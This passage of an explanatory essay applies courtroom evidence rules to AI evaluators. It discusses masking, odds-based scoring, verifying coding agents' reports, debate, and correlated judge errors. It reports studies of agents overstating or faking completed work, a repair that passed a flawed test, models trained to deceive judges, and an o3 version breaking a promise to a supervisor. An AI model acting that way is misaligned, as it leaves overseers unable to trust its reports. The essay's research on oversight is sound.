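A warning that the record was incomplete and might omit replacements restored most of the lost catches for Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, though the improvement for Claude was not statistically significant. It helped Gemma 4 much less. This warning may have worked better than the one about earlier scores because it identified what was wrong with the source. Mock jurors also disregarded a recording more consistently when the judge called it unreliable. But the warning also brought back false alarms, because the evaluators again had to guess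 from the texts whether a newer document replaced an older one or only updated it.

### What masking leaves behind

Masking works best when the label is the only clue to the source. It was enough in Chae and colleagues' experiment, where the selections contained none of the evaluators' own wording, but ordinary prose contains other clues. Ansari and colleagues hid the models' names and told the evaluators not to guess them, but the evaluators still favoured their own answers.

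A developer can try to mask style as well. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages and then compare their own answers with those of other models. When the evaluator's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, replacing two words in the evaluator's answer with synonyms made the evaluator less likely to choose it.

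They then had the evaluator paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in its own style. This made the evaluator more likely to choose its own wrong answer. With no difference in style, it apparently chose the answer it agreed with. Masking can't remove this preference, because an evaluator has to use its own beliefs about what is correct. The developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on those beliefs, such as an answer key or a second evaluator that tends to make different mistakes.

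Some texts also identify their authors, such as an answer to a tax question that begins, "In my twenty years as a tax inspector". A program that deletes only the author field will miss this, and one that deletes the whole sentence may remove something relevant if the sentence also describes what inspectors do in practice. Even if the text is carefully edited, an evaluator may infer the author's profession from the vocabulary, as a juror can work out who "the other person" in a confession is.

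### Scoring content and source separately

Masking an informative source throws away evidence. Separate scoring keeps that evidence but controls how much it counts. Suppose a developer wants to accept answers to tax questions only if they are at least 90% likely to be correct. Experts have checked 1,000 earlier answers and found 500 correct and 500 wrong, so a new answer starts with even odds of being correct.

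The evaluator reads the new answer without source information and grades it "strong". It gave that grade to 300 of the 500 correct answers (60%) and 75 of the 500 wrong ones (15%). The grade therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the chance that the answer is correct to 80%.

A separate program then looks up the author, who is an accredited tax adviser. Among the earlier answers with a strong grade, advisers wrote 150 of the 300 correct ones (50%) and 15 of the 75 wrong ones (20%). The ratio for the source is 2.5. The rule is to multiply the odds:

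1 × 4 × 2.5 = 10

Odds of 10 to 1 equal a probability of about 91%, so the developer accepts the answer. If someone who isn't an adviser had written it, the source ratio would be 0.625 (50% divided by 80%) and the probability 71%, so the answer would go to a human checker.

The source ratio has to be calculated from answers with the same grade. Suppose that among all 1,000 answers, advisers wrote 40% of the correct ones and 8% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 5. Multiplying by 5 instead of 2.5 would give a probability of 95%, which is too high. Advisers tend to write answers that look strong, and the grade already reflects that, so using 5 would count it twice. Giving full weight to a second witness who repeats what the first said is the same mistake.

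A masked evaluator has to treat each of the 375 strong answers as 80% likely to be correct. If the developer keeps to the 90% standard, the evaluator can't accept any of them without a further check. With the source, it can accept 165 of them, 15 of which are wrong. Seeing the source would no longer help if the evaluator could check every step of an answer itself.

Separate scoring also records how much the source changed the probability. A reviewer can see that the author's profession raised it from 80% to 91%. Evaluators' written reasons, by contrast, often leave out a label that changed the verdict. A developer who thinks it unfair to use someone's profession can set the source ratio to 1 for everyone, even if this makes the scores less accurate.

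The method needs reliable labels and plenty of checked answers. In this example, the ratio of 2.5 depends on only 15 wrong answers by advisers. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6 to 4, so the true probability could be anywhere from 86% to 94%, a range that includes the developer's standard. The ratio can also become outdated, for instance if advisers start submitting answers that a model wrote for them.

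Each kind of source information needs its own test, because two kinds can have opposite effects. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models decide refund requests and similar claims after seeing three past cases. On borderline requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 42 percentage points. When the researchers left the decisions out, past cases with facts that supported approval lowered the rate by 26 points compared with cases that supported denial, perhaps because the new request looked weaker beside them. If a developer swapped whole cases, changing facts and decisions together, these effects would partly cancel, and the developer might conclude that past cases hardly matter.

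*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) tests a more general way of correcting an evaluator by a fixed rule. Suppose an evaluator is 80% confident whenever it prefers an answer from its own model family, but human raters agree with only 65% of those choices. CallM learns from such comparisons to lower the confidence to about 65%. It makes such corrections for many groups of cases at once, such as those where one answer is longer. It can reduce a bias nobody has named if the pattern of errors shows up in the features it uses. Naming the group gives a stronger guarantee, because CallM doesn't have to infer which cases belong to it. On five benchmarks, CallM reduced these errors and also made the evaluators' choices more accurate.

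But accuracy here means agreement with human raters, so if decorative citations impress the raters too, the correction will preserve that preference. The correction must also vary by document, because the label effects Popov measured raised some scores and lowered others, and one average adjustment can't fix both.

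## Checking an AI system's claims about its own work

Suppose a booking program sometimes gives two people the same room, and a developer asks a coding agent (an AI model that can edit files and run commands) to fix it. The agent changes the program and reports, "I fixed the double bookings. All tests passed." An evaluator has to decide whether to accept the work.

When an agent reports that the tests passed, a lawyer would first ask what the report is meant to prove. Even if it is false, the report proves that the agent claimed success, and it may help the evaluator decide which files to read first. If the command log contains no test run, the report and the log together prove that the agent misreported its work. But the report proves that the tests passed only if the agent is right, and a court would treat it as hearsay if it were offered for that purpose.

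The hearsay rule covers only people's statements, but the reason for it also applies to an AI agent's report on its own work. An evaluator that reads only the report can't tell whether the agent ran the tests, misread the results, or edited the program afterwards. If the evaluator asks the agent whether it is sure, the answer is another statement from the same source.

### Better evidence than the report

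The agent's short report makes or implies several claims, and the evaluator can check each one against something other than the agent's word.

| Question | How the report could be wrong | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent run the tests? | It planned to, or ran only some | The log of commands |
| Did they pass? | It read a summary that left out a failure | The complete test output |
| Did it test the code it submitted? | It edited the program after the run | A fresh run on the submitted files |
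| Do the tests cover the problem? | No test tries to book one room twice | The test files, and a new test based on the request |
| Did it finish the job? | The website still uses the old booking code | The changed files, and a trial booking on the website |

A log is better evidence than the agent's report only if the agent can't write or edit the log. A fresh run is usually better still. If the evaluator runs the same tests on the submitted files, the agent's word about those tests adds nothing, just as the guard's answer added nothing once the manager had watched the same recording. The evaluator should use the developer's copy of the tests in case the agent changed its own. *Beyond the Text* (2026) applies this kind of check to research papers written by agents. A reviewing agent plans a run for each experimental claim, executes the paper's code and compares the results with the claim.

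Evaluators also need a rule for what counts as a check. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts running tests, trying the program on a real input and inspecting the finished files, but not a remark such as "looks correct". *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) rejects evidence from the wrong stage of the work. For example, a plan to run the tests doesn't prove that the agent ran them, and attempting a fix doesn't prove that it worked.

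An evaluator can't repeat some actions, such as sending an email, so it needs a record of them from outside the agent. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), the agent must give the location of the evidence for each claim, and the system then retrieves that evidence. The system compares exact claims, such as a sum of money, mechanically with the stored value. For claims that need interpretation, it uses a separate model that sees only the claim and the retrieved passage. If the system can't retrieve the evidence, it rejects the claim. This sensibly puts the burden of proof on the agent, but a rejected claim may still be true.

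### How often the reports are wrong

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports that coding agents gave to developers on public software projects. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or failed to support. The paper also examined 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what it had achieved.

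Often the agent had done real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the code to the wrong place, so the developer's request was still unfinished. Another tested whether a plugin would start, using a stand-in for the service it connects to, and assured the user that it would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. In both cases the tests had passed, but that wasn't enough to establish the outcome the agent reported. We can't tell from such records whether an agent was dishonest or mistaken, but the evaluator needs the same evidence in either case.

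Faking the work seems to be rarer than overstating it. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent setups small programming jobs that each had a tempting shortcut. Two setups took the shortcut and reported the job as done in 2 of their 12 runs, and most never did. But a setup that did this 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing it in only 12 runs.

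Even an accurate report of passing tests can be weak evidence that the program works. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), 59% of failed submissions by ten models came after a clean run of the agent's own tests. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents add features to a program in stages. When an agent's own tests passed at the end of a stage, the work passed the benchmark's hidden tests only 52.7% of the time. For stages of the same task where some agents' own tests passed and others' failed, the work passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time when the agent's own tests passed and 47.9% when they failed. The odds of success were therefore only about 1.2 times as high after a pass.

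A fresh run can't fix this if the test is inadequate. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a repair to Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold back output for a moment, and a "flush" command should send it on immediately. One such command in Django had no effect. The model Qwen3-Coder left the command broken but made the program flush every time it wrote anything.

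The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked only whether a flush had happened at some point. Qwen's repair passed because writing the text had caused a flush. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before giving the command, the repair failed. It also crashed on a type of output that the original program could handle. In legal terms, the passing test was relevant but not sufficient, since an evaluator that reran it would have confirmed the agent's report and still accepted a bad repair.

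### What an evaluator needs to see

Evaluators also check summaries, answers and research reports, for which there may be no tests to run. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what evaluators saw while keeping the work the same. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved a passage with a price range, but answered that the cost could not be determined. An evaluator that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the passage, it noticed the error.

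Access to the source documents affected accuracy more than the choice of evaluator did. Kumar and colleagues tested three models on whether documents supported 1,100 claims. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of unsupported claims a model flags and the share of supported claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive model cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but it did much worse without the documents than the cheapest did with them.

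The researchers tested whether comparing against a correct answer works as well as checking the source. They had an evaluator judge news summaries and gave it the original article, a correct summary written by a person, or both.

| Shown with the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
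| Correct summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article and correct summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Adding the correct summary undid most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because an article has many acceptable summaries, so an evaluator may mark a true sentence as unsupported when it doesn't appear in the summary provided. But on questions with a single right answer, providing that answer gave a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.852 for the source material and 0.645 for neither. A reference solution to the booking problem may therefore mislead an evaluator, because programmers can prevent double bookings in several ways. It is safer to give the evaluator the original request and the results of a fresh run.

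False complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer when the researchers gave the evaluator passages from another question, and fell to 7.5 when they gave it the correct retrieved passages. With only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the text, the evaluator found nearly as many errors as with the whole source, though it made slightly more false complaints.

An evaluator without the right material can also make the work worse. In another experiment, a model revised its answers after reading an evaluator's complaints. When the evaluator had not seen the instructions the answers were meant to follow, the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. When the model was told to revise but given no complaints, the share rose to 87%.

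Official records need checking as well. In tests by Shah and colleagues, evaluators missed outdated citations because they relied on an incomplete record. The researchers also tried changing the record's entry from "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was literally true. This hardly helped GPT-5.5, which caught 10 of the 24 outdated citations instead of 9. It caught all 24 when the same record was presented as an unverified note from an automated tagger. An evaluator may make the same mistake with an agent's report that mentions no failing tests, which would be true even if the agent ran no tests.

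The evaluator's answer form can hide a conflict between the record and the documents if it has no option for reporting one. When the researchers added that option, Gemini 3.1 Pro used it for 14 of the 24 outdated citations, while the other three models rarely or never used it.

Citations in an agent's research report need the same scrutiny. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the cited page supported the claim only 39–77% of the time, depending on the model. A working link, like the confirmation that the cash box was missing, is little reason to trust the rest of the claim, because even a careless author can easily provide one.

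Searching more made the citations less reliable. As the limit on GPT-5.4's searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17%. Some of these failures may come from the scoring method, which applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, even if it was meant for only some of them. The study measured only whether the cited page supports the claim, and the page may be wrong.

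Evaluators can do much better if they look for evidence themselves. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) describes a comparison of two evaluators on programming tasks. The one that could inspect an agent's steps disagreed with the majority of human evaluators 0.3% of the time, while the one that saw only the final output disagreed 31% of the time.

### Cross-examination by another model

A lawyer who cross-examines a witness wants to find mistakes that the witness's own side would leave alone. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a similar arrangement for AI in *AI Safety via Debate*. Two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Irving and his colleagues hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one, which would let a judge supervise models that know more than the judge does.

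Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may ask it questions. Consultancy is like hearing a witness without an opposing lawyer. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), in the experiments that found judges less accurate under consultancy than under debate, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. These conditions are harsher than in most real uses, where a model can argue for its own best answer.

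Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal removed that handicap in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). A model solved a programming problem or logic puzzle and argued for its own solution. In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1 score, which averages its performance on correct and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges that reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

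| Solver and critic | Judge | Change with debate (points) | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4, not significant | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, not significant | 67% | 53% |

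Debate helped the first three judges, mostly by making them less likely to accept wrong solutions. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points.) In these three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once there was a critic, tending to summarise its objections as testimony instead of testing them. Five pairs are too few to tell whether these differences or the models' general ability explain the results.

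A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement. But the judges who benefited were only about as accurate as the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could apparently have used its verdict alone. A judge is more useful when the critic might be trying to mislead, but this experiment didn't test that case.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested human and AI judges on little-known scientific and technological developments. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, a statistically significant change, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. However, the percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after a debate and 39 of 80 after a consultancy, and the difference between those final rates is not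 significant (p is about 0.24). The case for debate therefore depends heavily on the debate group's low starting accuracy.

The AI judges gave mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved in accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not quite significant. None of three small open-weight models improved, and one of them, Gemma 3 4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

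A weak judge may sometimes do better when two models work together than when they argue against each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judges' performance by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. However, the two models can agree on a mistake, and the judge then hears no objection to it.

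Debate can also help when the judge's verdicts train the model that writes the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge gradually became worse at telling the trained model's right answers from its wrong ones. Adding a critic kept the judge accurate for much longer and raised the trained model's best accuracy by about two percentage points. They had to limit the length of the critiques because long ones persuaded the judge too easily.

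A critic reviewing the booking program would help most by finding a case that makes it fail, such as two requests for the same room in the same second. The evaluator can run that case without trusting either the agent or the critic. If the critic only says that the code looks unsafe, the evaluator has one more unsupported claim to assess.

### Testing the evaluator

A developer also needs a reason to trust the evaluator. Like a judge screening an expert under Rule 702, the developer can test the evaluator on work of known quality before relying on its judgments.

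One way to check an AI system's claims about its own work is to plant errors for it to find. Shah and colleagues planted outdated citations and paired each with correct answers that a careless evaluator might also reject. One gave the same citation but asked about a date before the document had been replaced. Another cited an old document that a newer one had updated without replacing. In a pilot, one model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date in question, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on the planted errors.

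The researchers also required the evaluator to give the right reason for a complaint to count as a detection. Claude Opus 4.5 complained about 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the current document, but it never said the document was out of date. Counting any complaint as a detection would credit an evaluator with finding errors it had not identified.

Yang and colleagues suggest a similar test for agents' reports. The developer writes three reports on the same work, one accurate, one overstated and one too cautious. The evaluator should give the work the same score each time, but the score for the report should change. For the booking program, this would show whether "All tests passed" had raised the evaluator's opinion of the code. The overcautious report matters because an agent could otherwise avoid false claims by reporting almost nothing.

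Small validation sets can be misleading. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) notes that an evaluator could match five human labels by giving the same answer every time for each criterion.

Error rates also have to come from the kind of task the evaluator will be used on. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, seeing the source greatly improved evaluators' accuracy on short claims but raised it only from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On two sets of translations from English, seeing the source made the evaluator find fewer errors. An evaluator that has done well on short claims may therefore do badly on a long report.

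The share of flagged claims that are actually unfaithful depends on how common unfaithful claims are, too. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in an agent's report with the agent's records. It flagged 87% of the unfaithful claims and about 2.2% of the faithful ones, a likelihood ratio of about 39. Roughly a fifth of the claims in the test were unfaithful, so 91% of its flags were correct. If only 2% of an agent's claims were unfaithful, only about 44% of the flags would be correct at the same error rates.

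Some of the detector's false alarms came from too strict a standard of proof. In one case, an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The file had not existed before and the command had succeeded, so the human annotators accepted the claim. The detector flagged it because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. A factfinder may draw ordinary inferences from circumstantial evidence, and a good evaluator should be able to do the same.

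A model that helps measure another model's accuracy also needs testing. Kumar and colleagues used a model to decide whether an evaluator's complaint matched an error that a person had marked. When they tested it on complaints paired with errors from unrelated texts, it wrongly accepted only 3 of 598 pairs. But on real pairs from the news summaries, it accepted 91% of the complaints made by evaluators that had seen the article, while a second model accepted 72%. The first model was good at rejecting obvious mismatches, but the choice of model still affected how many errors the evaluators seemed to find.

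Developers should also disclose conflicts of interest, such as an evaluator grading its own output, since many models favour their own answers. Shah and colleagues disclosed that an AI assistant had written their test software, analysed the results and drafted the paper, and that the assistant's developer also made one of the models they tested, so readers can look more closely at that model's results. But disclosure doesn't remove a bias, just as telling a jury about a witness's grudge doesn't make the witness impartial. The developer still needs to compare the evaluator's verdicts with independently checked answers or an unrelated evaluator's verdicts.

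## Where the comparison with a court breaks down

The case for borrowing from the law of evidence to design AI evaluators has three premises:

1. Courts and AI evaluators face the same problem, which is deciding how far to believe a claim given what it asserts and who or what made it.
2. The rules of evidence solve that problem in court.
3. Whatever makes the rules work in court is also present when the factfinder is a model.

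None of the three is completely true, so a developer can't just copy the rules and expect them to work. How each one fails affects which rules are worth copying.

### Rules with other aims

Courts exclude some evidence even though it would make verdicts more accurate. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Davis v. United States* (2011), police had found a revolver during a car search that binding court decisions allowed at the time. A later decision made such searches unlawful, and Davis wanted the revolver excluded, although the lawfulness of the search had no bearing on how much the revolver proved. The Supreme Court refused, holding that the "sole purpose" of excluding evidence from unlawful searches is to deter future ones, and that the deterrence must outweigh the serious harm exclusion does. Excluding the revolver would not have served that purpose, because the police had followed the law as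 courts had stated it.

Courts also give up some accuracy by recognizing privilege. A client's confession to a lawyer may be excellent evidence, but courts keep it out so that clients can speak frankly to their lawyers.

Other rules protect the accused. The U.S. Supreme Court's *California v. Green* (1970) describes Sir Walter Raleigh's 1603 trial for treason. Much of the case against him came from statements by a man named Cobham, who had since retracted them in writing. Raleigh wanted Cobham to testify, but the prosecution never produced him, and the court convicted Raleigh. Questioning Cobham might have made the verdict more accurate, but the Confrontation Clause now gives defendants a right to question an absent witness even when a judge thinks the witness is reliable.

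A developer should therefore find out what a rule is for before copying it. Tests can show whether a rule meant to improve accuracy does so, but if the rule has another aim, the developer has to decide whether to share that aim. An evaluator that checks a coding agent has no reason to ignore a log of failed tests just because a technician broke company procedure when copying it. But students and job applicants may deserve a chance to answer the evidence an evaluator uses against them, even if their answers seldom change the result.

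Developers can also have their own reasons for something like privilege. A model that is penalized for what it writes in its private reasoning may learn to stop writing it there. A developer might therefore exclude that reasoning from the score, accepting a less accurate score now so that the reasoning stays informative.

### A factfinder who has already read the evidence

In a jury trial, the judge can send the jurors out, hear the disputed evidence and exclude it, so the jurors never learn what it was. When a single model must decide whether it may use a source label and then score the work, it has already read the label before it starts scoring. It is like a judge sitting without a jury, and experiments have found that judges often fail to ignore evidence they have excluded.

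A developer can avoid this by using a separate call to mask the work. The evaluator then starts with a fresh context, without the material the first call removed, so the same model can mask the work and evaluate it, which no person could do. If forbidden material gets through, the developer can delete it and run the evaluator again, whereas a court would need new jurors.

The first call may still pass on an opinion of the work, and a fresh context doesn't remove what the model learned in training. An evaluator may recognise a famous text without its label, or may have read the answer key to a public test. Lawyers and judges can ask potential jurors what they have heard about a case, but a developer often can't find out what a model has read. It is safer to test the evaluator on material written after its training ended.

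### No oath and no punishment

In *Green*, a sixteen-year-old named Melvin Porter told police that Green had supplied him with marijuana. At trial, Porter claimed that he had been on LSD and couldn't remember who supplied the marijuana. The Supreme Court held that the Confrontation Clause did not forbid using his earlier statements as proof if Green could fully cross-examine him at trial. The Court said that confrontation provides an oath backed by the penalty for perjury, cross-examination, and a chance for the jury to watch the witness's demeanour.

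A model can write the words of an oath, but nobody can fine or imprison it for breaking the oath. The nearest thing to punishment is training, where a developer can lower a model's score for false reports so that it makes fewer of them. A witness can be prosecuted for a particular lie years later, but a model's training is normally over once the developer releases it, so an agent that falsely reports "All tests passed" faces no penalty when someone discovers the truth.

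Cross-examination is also less effective with a model. A model will answer any number of questions, and its answers may contradict one another in revealing ways, but it risks nothing by answering falsely. A model has no demeanour to observe, but this matters less. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, lists demeanour among the salient but weakly informative or irrelevant cues that can distort judges' predictions.

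An evaluator should therefore not give an agent's promise or assurance extra weight for being solemnly worded. Developers can still make a person bear some of the risk of an error. For example, a company that sells an agent's work can guarantee the result and pay if it is wrong, which gives its employees a reason to check it.

### Copies of a model are not independent witnesses

If two people will testify about the same event, either side can ask the judge to keep one out of the courtroom while the other speaks. This helps because witnesses often influence one another by talking or listening. But running AI models separately doesn't remove any errors they share from training on similar text with similar methods.

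Researchers measure the problem by recording which cases each evaluator gets wrong and calculating the average correlation, ρ, between the errors of different evaluators. The effective number of independent votes in a panel of n evaluators is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0, nine votes count as nine. If ρ is 1, they count as one.

Asking one model several times adds very little. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that repeated verdicts by the same model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the formula, five votes from one Qwen3 model count as about 1.0 independent vote, and five from one MiniMax model count as about 1.3 or 1.4.

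Using different models helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, all from 2025 or earlier. In one test, the models had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent errors would have given the panel about 94%. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8 effective votes, so people share errors too, but fewer.

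Some of these shared errors may come from a shared interpretation of "contradiction" rather than a false belief. People disagreed about many of the sentences, and when all nine models were wrong, about half of their wrong answers came from calling something a contradiction when most people did not. Models that apply the term more readily than most people would make this "mistake" together. But extra votes wouldn't bring the panel closer to what most people think.

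Newer and more accurate models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, whereas three independent evaluators with the same accuracy would reach about 98%. Using a different kind of model does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model called Jev.

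Independence is not enough either. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones, the effective number of votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority's accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, below what the three leading models had achieved without them. An evaluator that tosses a coin makes errors that are independent of everyone else's, but its vote is worthless. (On a second set of pairs, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.)

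Developers should therefore measure shared errors on answers whose quality they already know. They should also treat each case, rather than each vote, as one observation when testing whether one system is better than another. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 pairs from one category of questions. In 28% of the samples, the difference between two sets of answers was statistically significant only if they treated all ten evaluators' votes as independent. In two other categories, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

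### Training against the evaluator

A witness usually testifies before a jury once, and the jurors don't tell the witness how convincing each answer was. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, an evaluator scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. After thousands of rounds, the model may have learned to give better answers, or to give wrong answers that the evaluator accepts.

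Training can make an evaluator's error rates much worse even if the evaluator doesn't change. Suppose it accepts 90% of correct answers, 1% of ordinary wrong answers, and 95% of one unusual kind of wrong answer. If that kind makes up 1% of wrong answers before training, the evaluator accepts about 1.9% of wrong answers overall, and its approval has a likelihood ratio of about 46. If training raises the share to 50%, the evaluator accepts 48% of wrong answers and the ratio drops to about 1.9. The developer's original validation was accurate for the earlier mix of answers, but it doesn't apply to the new one.

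Something like this happened when Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems without a critic. The model learned to use authoritative language and to declare problems flawed, and it scored well with wrong answers. The evaluator's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The researchers could see the decline because they knew the correct answers, but a developer who relies on an evaluator because nobody knows the answers would see only rising scores.

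A good result on a fixed test doesn't show how well an evaluator will work when it is used to train other models. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) taught small evaluators to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Some evaluators reasoned before scoring and others did not, and learning to imitate the larger model made the difference between the two kinds on a fixed test much smaller. The researchers then used the evaluators to train other models. The evaluators that didn't reason kept giving the models they trained higher scores, while gpt-oss-120b began to rate those models' answers lower.

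Models trained with the evaluators that reasoned also got higher ratings from gpt-oss-120b, but they had learned to write answers that deceived it. Such answers also deceived GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training. A small Llama model trained this way beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time when GPT-4.1 judged creative writing. A second evaluator can therefore miss the problem if it shares the first one's weaknesses.

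A model may also learn to care about what its grader wants, whatever the task. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences.

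In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish a programming task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version had broken the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents about finishing did not make it less honest, but those about honesty made it much more honest.

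These results affect how strongly a model's good record supports the conclusion that it is honest. Suppose an honest model always keeps its promise. When the grader seems to reward honesty, an honest model is only about 1.1 times as likely to keep its promise as the late version of o3, which keeps it 91% of the time. When the grader seems to reward finishing, the honest model is about 7.7 times as likely to keep it. Passing a test of honesty is therefore much stronger evidence if the model thinks that lying will be rewarded.

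The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the models' beliefs about the grader. The experiment shows that o3 became more sensitive to a grader's wishes, but it doesn't show that o3 became better at fooling one. On neutral matters of programming style, later versions were generally more inclined to side with the grader, while their preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law changed much less. This makes it less likely that later versions were just paying more attention to everything in the documents.

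A developer who trains a model against an evaluator should measure the result with checks that were not used in training. The developer should also retest the evaluator on the trained model's answers, because the model may have learned to exploit mistakes the evaluator did not make on older answers.

### What developers can do with evaluators but courts can't do with juries

A court can't erase jurors' memory of a trial and have them hear the same case again with a different name on a statement. A developer can do the equivalent with an evaluator as often as necessary, which is how Popov found that the same text received different scores under different filenames. Højmark and colleagues reversed one belief in two copies of the same model and compared what the copies did, which would be even less feasible with a witness.

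Rerunning an evaluator can also reveal influences that nobody would think to ask a juror about. Yang, Hou and Yang swapped the order of the two answers in each pair. The smallest Qwen3 model changed its verdict in 32% of pairs, and even MiniMax-M2.7, a much more accurate evaluator, did so in 14.7%. A developer can run every comparison in both orders and send the conflicting verdicts to a person. But verdicts that agree may still be wrong, since a model tends to repeat its errors.

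Developers can also test an evaluator on thousands of cases with known answers. If it accepts 40 of 2,000 wrong answers, it probably accepts between about 1.4% and 2.7% of wrong answers on similar work. Nobody has a comparable figure for juries, because the truth in a real trial is rarely known independently of the verdict, and mock trials differ from real ones.

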